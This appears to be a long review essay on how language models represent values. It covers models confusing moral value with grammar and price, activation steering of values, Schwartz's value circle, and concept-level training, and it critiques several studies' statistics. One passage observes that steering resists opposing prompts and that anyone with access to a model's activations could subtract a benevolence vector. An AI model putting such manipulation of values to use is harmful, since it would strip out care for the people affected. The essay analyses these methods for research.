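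Whitening, which spreads the vectors equally in all directions, reduces such side effects, but it also reduced the average correlation with people's ratings by about 20%, equivalent to a drop from 0.5 to 0.4. The overlap between soft and kind in the embeddings therefore seems to reflect associations that people make. However, the survey measured associations, not moral judgements, and someone can associate winter with cruelty without thinking winter has done anything wrong.

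### Good deeds in bad grammar

Answers about two attributes can be correlated even when the attributes are not being confused. Someone who guesses the heights and weights of strangers perfectly will give correlated answers, because taller people are usually heavier. To detect confusion, researchers need a set of items in which the two attributes are unrelated, such as a group with equal numbers of heavy and light people at every height.

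Cho and colleagues built two such sets in their study of value entanglement. For the first, they wrote 17 sentences about actions, seven moral, three neutral and seven immoral. Each sentence has four versions, ranging from correct English to English with at least four mistakes, so morality and grammar vary independently across the 68 sentences. The other set, also of 68, pairs each action with four background objects of different prices. Someone who donates a kidney to a stranger notices a $25 Casio on the nurse's wrist in one version and a far more expensive watch in another.

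One group of people rated the morality of the sentences in the first set from −10 to 10, and another rated their grammar, with 41 ratings for each sentence. The grammar rating of the sentence about donating a kidney fell from 8.88 in correct English to −7.00 in the worst version, but its moral rating fell only from 9.05 to 8.66. Across all 68 sentences, the correlation between moral and grammar ratings was 0.05, so people judged morality almost independently of grammar.

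Many models didn't. The same correlation was 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, 0.39 in the 72-billion-weight version, and 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B. The confusion was mostly in the grammar ratings. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and at only 0.06 with their grammar ratings, but its grammar ratings correlated at 0.72 with people's grammar ratings and at 0.45 with their moral ratings.

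For example, it gave a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 for grammar, and a sentence about using "my retirement saving" to pay for clean water 9.29. Cho and colleagues present both sentences as grammatical, but the second has a mistake ("saving" for "savings"), which makes the gap more striking.

The price ratings showed the same one-way confusion, and in more models. The table gives the correlations for seven of them.

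| Model | Weights | Grammar ratings with people's grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with people's moral ratings | Price ratings with real price | Price ratings with moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | open | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | open | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | open | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | closed | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
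| GPT-5.4 Nano | closed | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | closed | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Recent closed models showed roughly no grammar effect, but GPT-3.5 had one of the largest, contrary to Cho and colleagues' report that closed models showed none. Several open models also had almost none, including Qwen3 32B, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, so whether a developer releases the weights probably doesn't explain the difference. Moral content affected the price ratings of some smaller closed models, such as GPT-5.4 Nano, but not those of the larger GPT-5.4.

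The price results are harder to interpret because the researchers compared the models' estimates with retail prices and didn't ask people to judge the objects' value. We therefore don't know whether people would also undervalue a clock in a story about a crime. The models' estimates would be wrong about the price even if people made the same mistake.

The prompt may have added to the effect. Its wording, "the value of the purchasable good involved in the scenario", is ambiguous for four of the seven immoral acts because they involve a second thing that someone could buy. In one, the narrator sells fake cancer medicine next to a wall clock. A model that rated the medicine instead of the clock would give a low price without confusing two kinds of value. Rewriting these sentences so each contains only one thing for sale would show how much of the effect remains.

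### Could rare sentences explain it?

A model's moral and grammar ratings could be correlated even if it represented the two separately. Sentences about atrocities and sentences full of mistakes are both unusual in ordinary text, and the model might give low ratings to anything unusual. Cho and colleagues tested this with perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity correlated at −0.589 with grammar ratings but only at −0.149 with moral ratings.

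A partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities are related once a third is held constant. For moral ratings $m$, grammar ratings $g$ and perplexity $p$, it is

$$r_{mg\cdot p}=\frac{r_{mg}-r_{mp}\,r_{gp}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{mp}^2)(1-r_{gp}^2)}}=\frac{0.46-(-0.149)(-0.589)}{\sqrt{(1-0.149^2)(1-0.589^2)}}\approx 0.47$$

The paper reports this correlation as 0.0491, with a probability below 0.001 of arising by chance. These can't both be right, because with 68 sentences a correlation at least that large would arise by chance about 70% of the time. The paper also calls the remaining correlation high, so the intended figure is almost certainly 0.491. The small difference from 0.47 may be because the researchers used the logarithm of perplexity.

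On that reading, rarity explains hardly any of the effect. In a second check, the researchers rewrote the sentences so that perplexity was about the same at every level of grammar, and the two kinds of rating still correlated at 0.40. The one-way pattern also counts against rarity as the explanation, since a model that rated unusual text lower should have given badly written sentences lower moral ratings too.

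### Where does the confusion come from?

The models' activations show a similar overlap. Cho and colleagues computed separate directions for moral, grammatical and economic value by subtracting averages and projected the test sentences onto them. In layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the projections onto the moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.75.

This is the layer with the highest correlation, and other layers can give very different results. Moral and economic projections correlated at 0.37 in layer 9 of the same model but at −0.80 in layer 17. Two other models had similar reversals in their middle layers. In those layers, the sentences about good deeds projected towards the cheap end, even though the models gave higher price ratings to the objects in those sentences. So the overlap at one layer may not even predict the direction of the error in a model's answers.

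Cho and colleagues suspect that the confusion arises because people use "good" and similar words for many kinds of merit. They found no relation between a model's size and the strength of the confusion, which they take as evidence against superposition, the idea that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Models trained on more text showed less confusion between morality and grammar, but this seems to be due mainly to the Qwen3 models.

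Post-training could also contribute to the overlap, since an assistant might learn to avoid giving high scores to anything harmful. But in a comparison of activations from three assistants and their base models, the base models' projections also overlapped, so post-training isn't necessary for it.

Post-training may still change the entanglement considerably. Cho and colleagues describe the entanglement as equal with and without post-training, but this fits only Qwen2.5 7B, where the two versions were indistinguishable in the layers they examined. In Mistral Small, the correlations in the two versions differed by 1.07 for grammar and 1.31 for price. Because both differences are greater than 1, the correlation must have been positive in one version and negative in the other.

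### Removing or reversing the moral component

Correlated projections don't show that the moral component affects the other ratings. To test this, Cho and colleagues changed it while the model was rating sentences, using a method called directional ablation. If $v$ is the moral direction scaled to length 1, then

$$x'=x-(x\cdot v)\,v\qquad\text{and}\qquad x''=x-2(x\cdot v)\,v$$

Single ablation removes the moral component of an activation $x$, and double ablation reverses its sign. Both leave the rest of $x$ unchanged. In the earlier two-dimensional example, $v$ is (1, 0), "rescue" is at (0.8, 0.6) and "theft" is at (−0.6, 0.8). Single ablation moves them to (0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8), so they no longer differ in moral value. Double ablation moves them to (−0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), so theft is now represented as good and rescue as bad.

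The researchers used double ablation because single ablation didn't produce reliable changes in the validation tests. Applying it to the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. The model's grammar ratings moved closer to people's, by amounts that varied between layers, and the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Ratings of unrelated attributes, such as the size of animals, didn't change consistently. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B gave similar results.

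This is good evidence that the moral component influences the other ratings. Cho and colleagues go further and attribute the improvement to removing moral information, but double ablation removes no information, since applying it again restores the original activation exactly.

In a simple model of the confusion, reversing the moral component shouldn't make grammar ratings more accurate. Suppose a language model's grammar rating is $0.8t+0.6m$, where $t$ is the sentence's true grammatical quality and $m$ is its moral value, and the two are unrelated and have the same spread. The rating correlates with $t$ at 0.8. Removing the moral component leaves $0.8t$, which correlates perfectly. Reversing it gives $0.8t-0.6m$, which correlates at 0.8 again, because the ratings are now inflated for cruel sentences as much as they were for kind ones.

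One possible explanation is that moral information reaches the rating by more than one route. If half of the 0.6 comes from the direction at the ablated layer and half from elsewhere, single ablation leaves $0.3m$ in the rating. Double ablation turns the first half into $-0.3m$, which cancels the second half. The moral ratings fit this explanation. Their correlation with people's ratings stayed at 0.68, but it should have become strongly negative if the model had relied only on the reversed direction.

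If so, the repair works by adding an opposite error of about the right size, and that size could differ between models and tasks. To test this, researchers could vary the ablation strength smoothly from 0 to 3 and see where the grammar ratings are most accurate. They could also remove the moral component at every layer at once, which should work better than reversing it at one layer if the information keeps returning by other routes.

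Even a reliable repair would make the model's moral ratings worse. A developer could apply it only for judging grammar or price, but the system would then have to identify which kind of good each task involves. Many real tasks involve several kinds at once, as when someone asks for help with a badly written but generous letter.

### Which overlaps are faults?

Kozlowski and colleagues treat overlapping directions as a faithful record of how people associate words, while Cho and colleagues treat overlapping values as a danger. The findings are compatible because people's own ratings overlap by different amounts in the two tests. For ordinary words, people's ratings on different scales overlap even more than the models' scores do. For sentences that vary morality and grammar independently, people's ratings correlate at 0.05 and Qwen2.5 7B's at 0.46, and the fault is the 0.41 by which the model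 exceeds people.

Whitening removes overlap between moral value and other kinds of good even where people's judgments show the same overlap. It would be better to measure people's overlap on the same items first and correct only the model's excess. Prices have a right answer, so developers could aim to remove all moral influence from the model's price estimates, even if people's estimates turned out to show some.

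Cho and colleagues' results are fairly encouraging for moral value. Every chat model they tested gave moral ratings that correlated with people's at 0.91 or more and hardly depended on grammar or price. The models' confusion between kinds of good affected their ratings of the other kinds.

Embedding models, which return one vector for a whole text, did worse. Cho and colleagues built the directions for these models from phrases such as "morally virtuous" and "well written". In an OpenAI embedding model, projections onto the grammar direction correlated at only 0.14 with people's grammar ratings but at 0.68 with their moral ratings. This may be partly because developers build embedding models for tasks like search, where a query with mistakes should match the same documents as a correct one. The embeddings may therefore contain little information about grammar, leaving the direction to pick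 up mainly the general goodness of "well written". In a Google embedding model, even the moral projections depended somewhat on grammar (a correlation of 0.33). A system that reads values from text embeddings, as value-as-semantics proposes, might therefore be less reliable than one that asks a chat model for a rating.

Telling the parts of morality apart is a different ability from telling moral value apart from other kinds of good, since a model could distinguish care from fairness and still treat good luck as a virtue. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into concerns such as care and fairness. It reports that projections of models' activations separate these concerns much as human labels do, and that the separation emerges in pretraining.

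Pleasure is closer to morality than grammar or price is, and Leshinskaya and Chakroff couldn't separate it from moral value in 2023. The 2026 study didn't include pleasure. A suitable set of sentences would vary an act's moral value independently of how the act turns out for the person who does it. For example, someone could return a lost wallet and get a reward, return it and miss the last train home, keep it and enjoy the money, or keep it and get caught. People should rate both returns as better than both thefts, though the outcome might influence their ratings somewhat. If a model's moral direction ranked keeping the wallet and enjoying the money above returning it and missing the train, it would be tracking pleasure at the expense of morality.

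## Can a model's values be changed by moving its representations while it runs?

Cho and colleagues reversed the moral component of a model's activations to repair its ratings of grammar and price. Other researchers use steering more ambitiously, to make a model prioritize a value such as honesty or tradition more, whatever the question. Because steering doesn't change the model's weights, its effect ends when the developer stops applying it.

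### From pairs of answers to a vector

The most common method, contrastive activation addition, starts with questions that have two answers each, one that expresses a value and one that doesn't. For security, the question might be whether to leave a steady job for a start-up. Researchers run the model on both answers, record the activation $a$ at one layer, and average the differences over $n$ questions:

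$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left(a_i^{+}-a_i^{-}\right),\qquad a\;\leftarrow\;a+\alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The second formula describes the steering. While the model answers a new question, a program scales the vector to length 1, multiplies it by a strength $\alpha$ and adds it to the activation. The same method works for character traits, whose vectors are called persona vectors.

Researchers still have to choose the layer and the strength. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, picked the layer where the two kinds of answer were easiest to separate, which was layer 15 in one of their models. Steering there worked best with a strength $\alpha$ between about 15 and 20, and larger values made the results worse.

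A fixed strength treats every activation alike. In the earlier two-dimensional example, adding (1, 0) moves not only "theft", which starts at (−0.6, 0.8), but also "rescue", which goes from (0.8, 0.6) to (1.8, 0.6) although it needed no correction. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, avoid this with a method called ConVA. They train a linear classifier to recognise the value and then compute the smallest shift $\epsilon$ that satisfies it:

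$$P(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}},\qquad v=\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad \epsilon=\frac{\ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0}-w\cdot a-b}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the classifier's probability that the activation expresses the value, and $P_0$ is the probability the researchers want it to reach. Suppose $w$ = (4, 0), $b$ = 0 and $P_0$ = 0.9. The classifier gives "theft" a probability of 0.08. Raising this to 0.9 takes a shift of (2.20 + 2.40)/4 = 1.15, which moves the activation to (0.55, 0.8). "Rescue" already has a probability of 0.96, so ConVA does not move it.

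Jin and colleagues apply the shift at every position in the text and at every layer where the classifier is more than 90% accurate. They leave out the last five layers, where steering made the text less fluent, perhaps because those layers mostly arrange the wording.

### A vector for security, or for passwords?

The classifier learns whatever separates its two sets of examples. When Jin and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o for texts that did and didn't express security, the texts that did often used words like "online", "digital" and "financial". The two sets shared only three of their 25 most frequent words. A classifier trained on these texts might detect computer security instead of the wish to be safe.

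They therefore had GPT-4o write a counterpart to each positive text, with the same people, setting and sentence structure but the opposite behaviour. This left only eight words unique to each set, mostly words about the value itself, such as "safe" and "unpredictability". About 100 pairs per value were enough.

Jin and colleagues also looked up which tokens each vector makes more likely in Llama 3, to see what the vectors contain. The tokens for achievement include "perseverance" and "persistence", and those for hedonism include "indulge" and "treats". But the tokens for security include "Installing" and "/security", so the matching seems not to have fully removed the computer sense of the word. The list for power contains "politician" among a good deal of gibberish, and Jin and colleagues report that power was one of the harder values to control.

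ConVA changed the answers of Llama 2 7B, an assistant from 2023. Three people judged that 79% to 87% of the model's answers put the target value first under ConVA, compared with 47% to 52% under contrastive activation addition and 30% to 43% when a prompt told the model to play someone with that value. They rated nearly all of the ConVA answers fluent, compared with about 86% for contrastive activation addition. ConVA worked about as well when the prompt told the model to play someone who violates the value, so a hostile user couldn't easily undo its effect with such a prompt.

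When steering was applied to all text, the model's score on four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 0.476 to 0.272, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Jin and colleagues therefore added a gate, a separate classifier that switches the steering on only if the question concerns a value. With the gate, the score was 0.455. The gate preserves knowledge only on questions it leaves unsteered, such as those about astronomy, so it doesn't help when a question involves both knowledge and a value. If a patient who prizes her independence asks whether she can safely live alone after a stroke, the gate should switch the steering on, and the medical content of the answer might then lose as much accuracy as the astronomy answers did.

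The measure of success is also rather crude. When asked whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of more personal ones, the unsteered model listed pros and cons, while the steered one praised tradition. This counts as a success, but someone who values tradition still weighs it against other things, and might miss a village feast for a daughter's graduation. A model that always sides with tradition doesn't value it in this sense.

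### From a definition to a decision

Jin and colleagues built their vectors from texts about people's behaviour, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked whether a direction learned from abstract descriptions of a value would also affect concrete choices. For each of ten values, such as equality, curiosity and courage, they had GPT-4o write 400 sentences about the value and 400 unrelated to it. The model under study then explained each sentence in its own words, and GPT-4o scored every word of the explanation from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind. They trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the studied model's activations. The best layers were usually in the middle of the model.

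The probes also worked on stories that never name the value. For example, a probe for curiosity should respond to a story about children who find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. In all six open models, each probe generally responded more strongly to texts about its own value than to texts about the other nine. Zhang and colleagues then used steering to test whether the information the probes detect affects what the model does.

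Zhang and colleagues added each probe's direction to the activations during three tasks. The model judged whether an abstract description or an event was relevant to the value, or chose between two actions. Steering shifted the judgements of events and the choices in the expected direction, but it hardly affected the judgements of descriptions. They suggest that abstract values may act as "stable anchors" that steering can't easily move.

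The selection of test items offers a simpler explanation. For events and choices, Zhang and colleagues removed items on which the model was already nearly certain, but they kept such items among the descriptions. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds of an answer, a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.73, but a probability of 0.99 rises only to 0.996. The same steering can therefore appear much weaker on items where the model is nearly certain. Zhang and colleagues note that the model gave extreme answers to the descriptions and that such answers resist steering. Comparing the shifts in log-odds would show whether abstract meanings really are harder to change.

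The shift in choices is the more important result for alignment, and it also has two possible explanations. If a model picks the fairer of two actions after someone adds the direction for equality, it might now give equality more weight. Or the topic of equality might just be more prominent, which would favour any option that mentions it. A test could separate these explanations by offering two actions that are equally about equality, such as joining a campaign for equal pay and joining one against it.

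### Schwartz's circle of values

If steering changes a value rather than a habit of speech, it should affect other values too. A person who comes to care more about power will probably care more about achievement and less about other people's welfare. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 1992 theory describes such relations by arranging basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

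The circle has four broad regions. Openness to change, which includes self-direction and stimulation, is opposite conservation, which includes security, conformity and tradition. Self-enhancement, which includes power and achievement, is opposite self-transcendence, which includes benevolence (care for the people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). The original theory has ten values. Later versions divide them more finely, splitting universalism, for instance, into concern for others, protection of nature, tolerance and objectivity.

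Abootorabi and colleagues used a version with 20 values and asked whether steering vectors form the same circle. If the values are evenly spaced, neighbours are 360/20 = 18 degrees apart, and two values $k$ steps apart should have a cosine similarity of

$$T=\cos(k\times 18^{\circ}),\qquad k=0,1,\dots,10$$

This gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

To build the vectors, the researchers assembled about 26,000 examples, each with a question, a value, an answer that expresses the value and an answer meant to be neutral. Nearly all of the examples come from a collection of 9,324 arguments that people had labelled with the values behind them. The researchers used the arguments as the answers that express a value and had a language model write the neutral ones. In a check of 100 examples, 89% of the generated answers were valid. The researchers sampled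 200 examples per value, subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each vector, and compared the 190 pairwise similarities with the circle's predictions.

### Differences in activations match the circle

They tested seven ways of making a vector. Four start from differences between activations: contrastive activation addition, SAS, SphericalSteer and ODESteer. SAS takes the differences between the features of a sparse autoencoder, SphericalSteer rotates the activation instead of adding to it, and ODESteer moves it in many small steps. The other three start from the behaviour the vector should produce. OPT and BiPO adjust a vector until the model prefers the desired answers, and COLD-Steer imitates the effect of one step of training.

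In the table, "match" is the rank correlation between the vectors' similarities and the circle's. "Gain" is how many percentage points more often the model, given two answers, picks the one that expresses the target value.

| Method | Made from | Match, Qwen3.5-9B base | Match, Qwen3.5-9B after instruction tuning | Gain, Qwen3.5-9B base | Match, Llama 3.1 8B | Gain, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
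| SAS | activations | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| Contrastive activation addition | activations | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | activations | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | activations | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | behaviour | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | behaviour | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | behaviour | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |
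| No steering (raw activations) | – | 0.22 | 0.13 | – | 0.24 | – |

All four methods that start from activations matched the circle better than the raw activations did, and none of the other three methods showed a reliable match. Abootorabi and colleagues' explanation is that a difference between activations has to reflect how the model represents the value, while a vector trained on behaviour only has to change the answer. Many directions can do that, including ones that have little to do with the value.

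They also say that the two groups steer the target value about equally well. That is roughly true on Qwen, except for COLD-Steer. On Llama, three of the four activation methods gained more than twice as much as any behavioural method. So the Llama results don't show that shortcut vectors work as well as meaningful ones. The behavioural vectors may also match the circle poorly on Llama partly because they aren't very good.

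Within a model family, larger models matched the circle better. With contrastive activation addition, the correlation was 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model, which has 0.8 billion weights, and 0.34, 0.41 and 0.46 in those with 2, 4 and 9 billion. It also rose with size in the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The family mattered too, since Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights reached only 0.38. All of these models are small by current standards.

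Every method gave a weaker match on the model that had been through instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. For SAS, the match fell from 0.51 to 0.33. The match also weakened for the raw activations, so the change seems to be in the model and not in one steering method. But the comparison involves only one pair of models, and the instruction-tuned model might organise its values differently from its base model without organising them worse.

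### How much does a correlation of 0.51 show?

Squaring 0.51 gives 0.26, so even the best vectors leave about three quarters of the variation in the ranks unexplained. The reported probability of getting such a match by chance is below 1 in 10 trillion, but that figure is unreliable because the standard test used to calculate it treats the 190 similarities as independent observations. They come from only 20 vectors, each of which appears in 19 pairs. For example, if benevolence has a cosine of 0.9 with both universalism and humility, those two must have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other, whatever the model has learned.

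A better test would shuffle the 20 labels around the circle many times and count how often a random order matches as well as the real one. The correlations near 0.5 would probably pass, since they recur in two models and with fresh examples. I am less sure of the weaker ones, such as 0.20.

Another problem is that many arguments have more than one label. The 9,324 arguments yielded about 25,500 examples, or 2.7 each. If people labelled an argument with both benevolence and universalism, it can contribute to both vectors and make them similar, even if the model doesn't relate the two values. When Abootorabi and colleagues gave preference to arguments with a single label, the match on Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.22 to 0.12 for raw activations. The gap between the two groups of methods remained. But only about half of the examples in this test had a single label, so shared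 arguments may still account for part of the match.

### Do related values move together?

Abootorabi and colleagues also steered models towards each value in turn and measured how their answers changed on the other 19. The effect tended to decline with distance around the circle when the vectors were made from activations. Vectors made from behaviour produced little such pattern on Qwen and the reverse pattern on Llama. They conclude that vectors that match the circle strengthen compatible values and suppress opposing ones.

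"Suppress" may be too strong a word, because the researchers first subtracted each vector's average effect from its results (and made a similar adjustment for values that are easy to move). For example, if steering towards benevolence adds 9 points to universalism, 3 to power, and 6 on average, the subtraction leaves universalism at +3 and power at −3, even though the model picks the answer that expresses power more often than it did before steering. A developer who wants less power-seeking would need the unadjusted figures.

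The match with the circle depends on a similar subtraction. Suppose the vectors for security and self-direction are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the average of all 20 vectors is (3, 0). The two vectors have a cosine of 0.8, but after the subtraction they are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are opposites. The shared part, (3, 0), might represent arguing from any value, since the contrasting answers were neutral. A shared part like this could help explain why Jin and colleagues, who compared their vectors directly, found that security and self-direction have similar directions even though they conflict in Schwartz's theory. Steering adds the whole vector, including the shared part.

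Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, tried to predict such side effects without assuming a circle. They gave two small models a questionnaire covering 17 values. The models answered while playing 100 invented roles, such as a female energy manager with a certain personality type, and while the researchers amplified one of 25 sparse-autoencoder features. A standard algorithm then turned the answers into a causal graph, in which an arrow from one value to another means that changing the first should change the second.

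On new roles and questions, values marked in the graph as likely to change did change 57% to 74% of the time, depending on the model and the method. But values marked as unaffected also changed 46% to 56% of the time. The graph therefore gives some information about side effects but is far from reliable. Cosine similarity between directions, which Kozlowski and colleagues used to predict side effects on ordinary words, would be a natural alternative to test on the same data.

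Kang and colleagues also compared their graphs with a reference graph and concluded that the models' values are structured differently from people's. But GPT-4o drew the reference graph from Schwartz's theory, so the comparison involves no human answers. The arrows in their graphs are also uncertain, because the algorithm normally assumes that no hidden factor influences two values at once, and a role does. For example, an energy manager may score higher on both achievement and caution without either value affecting the other.

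Amplifying a feature changed about four values on average, while prompting with a role changed 14.6 in one model and 7.7 in the other. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that feature steering is more precise. But a role describes a whole person, not a single value, so a prompt that names the value would be a fairer comparison.

### Is the circle the right standard?

Schwartz's theory describes how people's motives support or oppose one another. A model could capture these relationships without storing the values in a circle. Text-trained vectors often place opposites close together, as they do with "good" and "bad". Power and humility are opposing motives, but both concern status, so a model could represent them with similar vectors even if it correctly identifies them as conflicting.

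The even spacing is also an idealisation. Universalism takes up four of the 20 places and stimulation only one, because this version of the theory divides universalism into four. The formula also predicts a similarity of −1 between objectivity and wanting a stable society, though few people would consider them exact opposites. Abootorabi and colleagues acknowledge that even human questionnaires reproduce the circle only approximately. It would help to know how well human data match the formula, because 0.51 would be a very good result if people's own answers reached only 0.6.

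The researchers repeated the test with Moral Foundations Theory, which puts care and equality in one group and proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity in another. Vectors made from activations were more similar within these groups than between them, by 0.04 to 0.10, while the behavioural vectors showed little or no consistent difference. So the contrast between methods doesn't depend on the circle, though this theory makes a much looser prediction.

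Models can also be compared with people who have done the same task. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 models rank 140 moral statements in a Q-sort. This method forces participants to set priorities by fixing how many statements go in each of nine columns, with only eight in the top column and eight in the bottom. The people's rankings fell into three viewpoints, which the researchers named "Empathic Protection", "Civic Decency" and "Liberty & Accountability". Each model ranked the statements ten times at each of two settings for randomness.

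The models' priorities had little in common with this human structure. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest correlation, 0.176, on a measure that compares the distances between statements. GPT-5.1 had the highest, 0.372, on a measure that first rotates one structure to fit the other. Recent models weren't consistently closer to people than older ones.

Part of this gap may come from the method. The human structure reflects differences between people, whereas a model's structure reflects differences between repeated runs of the same model, some of which may be little more than noise. Two Qwen models gave the same ranking every time, so Zheng and colleagues couldn't compute a structure for them. A model that always gave exactly the typical person's ranking would have no score either. Comparing a model's average ranking directly with the closest human viewpoint avoids this problem, but the correlations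 were also weak, with a median of 0.143 and a maximum of 0.332.

The effect of wording is more troubling for anyone who wants to steer a model's values. When Zheng and colleagues rephrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average rankings correlated with the original ones at only 0.10 in one setting and 0.30 in the other. These are priorities that the model states, which may differ from the ones that guide its behaviour. Still, a researcher who steers the model needs to show that steering changes the priorities more than rewording the instructions does, and that the effect survives the same rewording.

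### Is steering better than asking?

A steering vector can help on some inputs but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on others. Tan and colleagues found this in 2024, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). An average gain of 10 points could therefore include many questions on which steering makes the results worse. Better training examples may not solve this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors built from several types of prompt and found that they performed similarly, while the size and reliability of the effect varied widely within and between datasets. One possible cause is that a single direction doesn't capture how a model represents some behaviours.

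The simplest alternative is to tell the model which value to express. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, asked an older model with 13 billion weights to continue 1,000 dialogues with a short reply that "aligns with the value" in question. This raised their score for how well the replies expressed the ten basic values from 0.57 to 0.83 out of 1. Self-direction improved most, from 0.39 to 0.85, while conformity rose only from 0.44 to 0.54. These figures are rough because an automatic detector with modest accuracy judged the replies.

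The broadest comparison so far favours prompting over steering. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models with 500 concepts. They measured how clearly the answers expressed each concept and how much each method harmed fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. Any method of steering activations that expressed the concepts better than a prompt written by a language model also caused more harm. Most methods did more harm when applied more strongly. Steering often still worked on questions in other languages, but its side effects tended to be worse.

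Jin and colleagues found the opposite, that ConVA did far better than prompting. The difference may lie mainly in the quality of the prompts, since theirs asked an old and cautious assistant to play a role, while Yang and colleagues had a language model write a suitable prompt for each concept. Yang and colleagues also didn't choose their concepts to represent values, and they steered at layer 20 wherever a method uses a single layer. Zhang and colleagues could best detect values in the larger of these two models at about layer 8. Steering might therefore do somewhat better on values with a better choice of layer.

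Yang and colleagues found that interventions trained directly for their effect tend to balance success and harm better than simple differences between activations. But Abootorabi and colleagues found that some vectors trained for their effect lose the relations between values. A developer who only wants more polite replies might prefer a trained vector, but one who wants the model's other values to change predictably has some reason to prefer a difference vector, even if it reduces fluency a little more.

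A later instruction can contradict a prompt, whereas ConVA held up against opposing prompts. This resistance helps whoever controls the steering, whatever their aims. Anyone who can run the model and access its activations could subtract the benevolence vector as easily as add it.

Any comparison also needs to control for the disturbance itself, because pushing an activation hard in an arbitrary direction can change a model's answers. As controls, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses vectors of the same length and vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels. If an honesty vector makes a model admit that a car's brakes are worn in 40% of conversations, and a shuffled vector does so in 35%, only the 5-point difference is evidence that the honesty direction itself had an effect.

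## Can training give a model human concepts and values, and does it keep them?

Unlike steering, training changes a model's weights, so its effects last until further training changes them. A developer could train a model to predict the right concept instead of the exact word, or reward it for outputs whose meaning is close to a stated goal. Measurements of meaning might also help keep a model's values steady while it learns something else.

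### Rewarding any word that fits

Next-word training accepts only one answer at each position. If a text reads "this sticker can be placed here", a model gets no credit for predicting "attached" or "put", although either would do. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, give credit for any word in a set of equivalents, $T^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}=-\log\sum_{t\in T^*}p(t\mid S),\qquad \mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next word}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}$$

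Here $S$ is the preceding text and $\lambda$ is the weight of the concept loss. Suppose a model gives "placed" a probability of 0.1, "attached" 0.2 and "put" 0.1. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.30, while the concept loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the total is 1.61. With $\lambda$ = 1, the total is 0.92 however the model divides the 0.4 among the three words.

The researchers applied this loss to nouns, verbs and adjectives that are single tokens, about 24% of the text, and used the ordinary loss for everything else. To build each set of equivalents, they took the model's 100 most likely words for that position and kept up to ten whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with the original word's. In a second version, an instruction-tuned model picked the equivalents. They trained nine open models on about 2 million tokens of web text.

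They then tested the models on nine collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Each sentence's vector was the average of its last-layer activations. The table gives the average correlation with the human ratings, multiplied by 100, for sets built from embeddings and $\lambda$ = 1.

| Model | Before | After ordinary further training | After concept training | After training with random sets |
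|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.3 | 54.2 | 55.1 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.1 | 53.5 | 54.5 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 52.5 | 52.9 | 44.2 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 42.5 | 44.2 | 48.5 | 18.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 45.4 | 46.4 | 48.3 | 35.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 41.6 | 43.7 | 45.6 | 33.4 |
| Falcon 3 1B | 53.3 | 54.4 | 55.1 | 50.6 |
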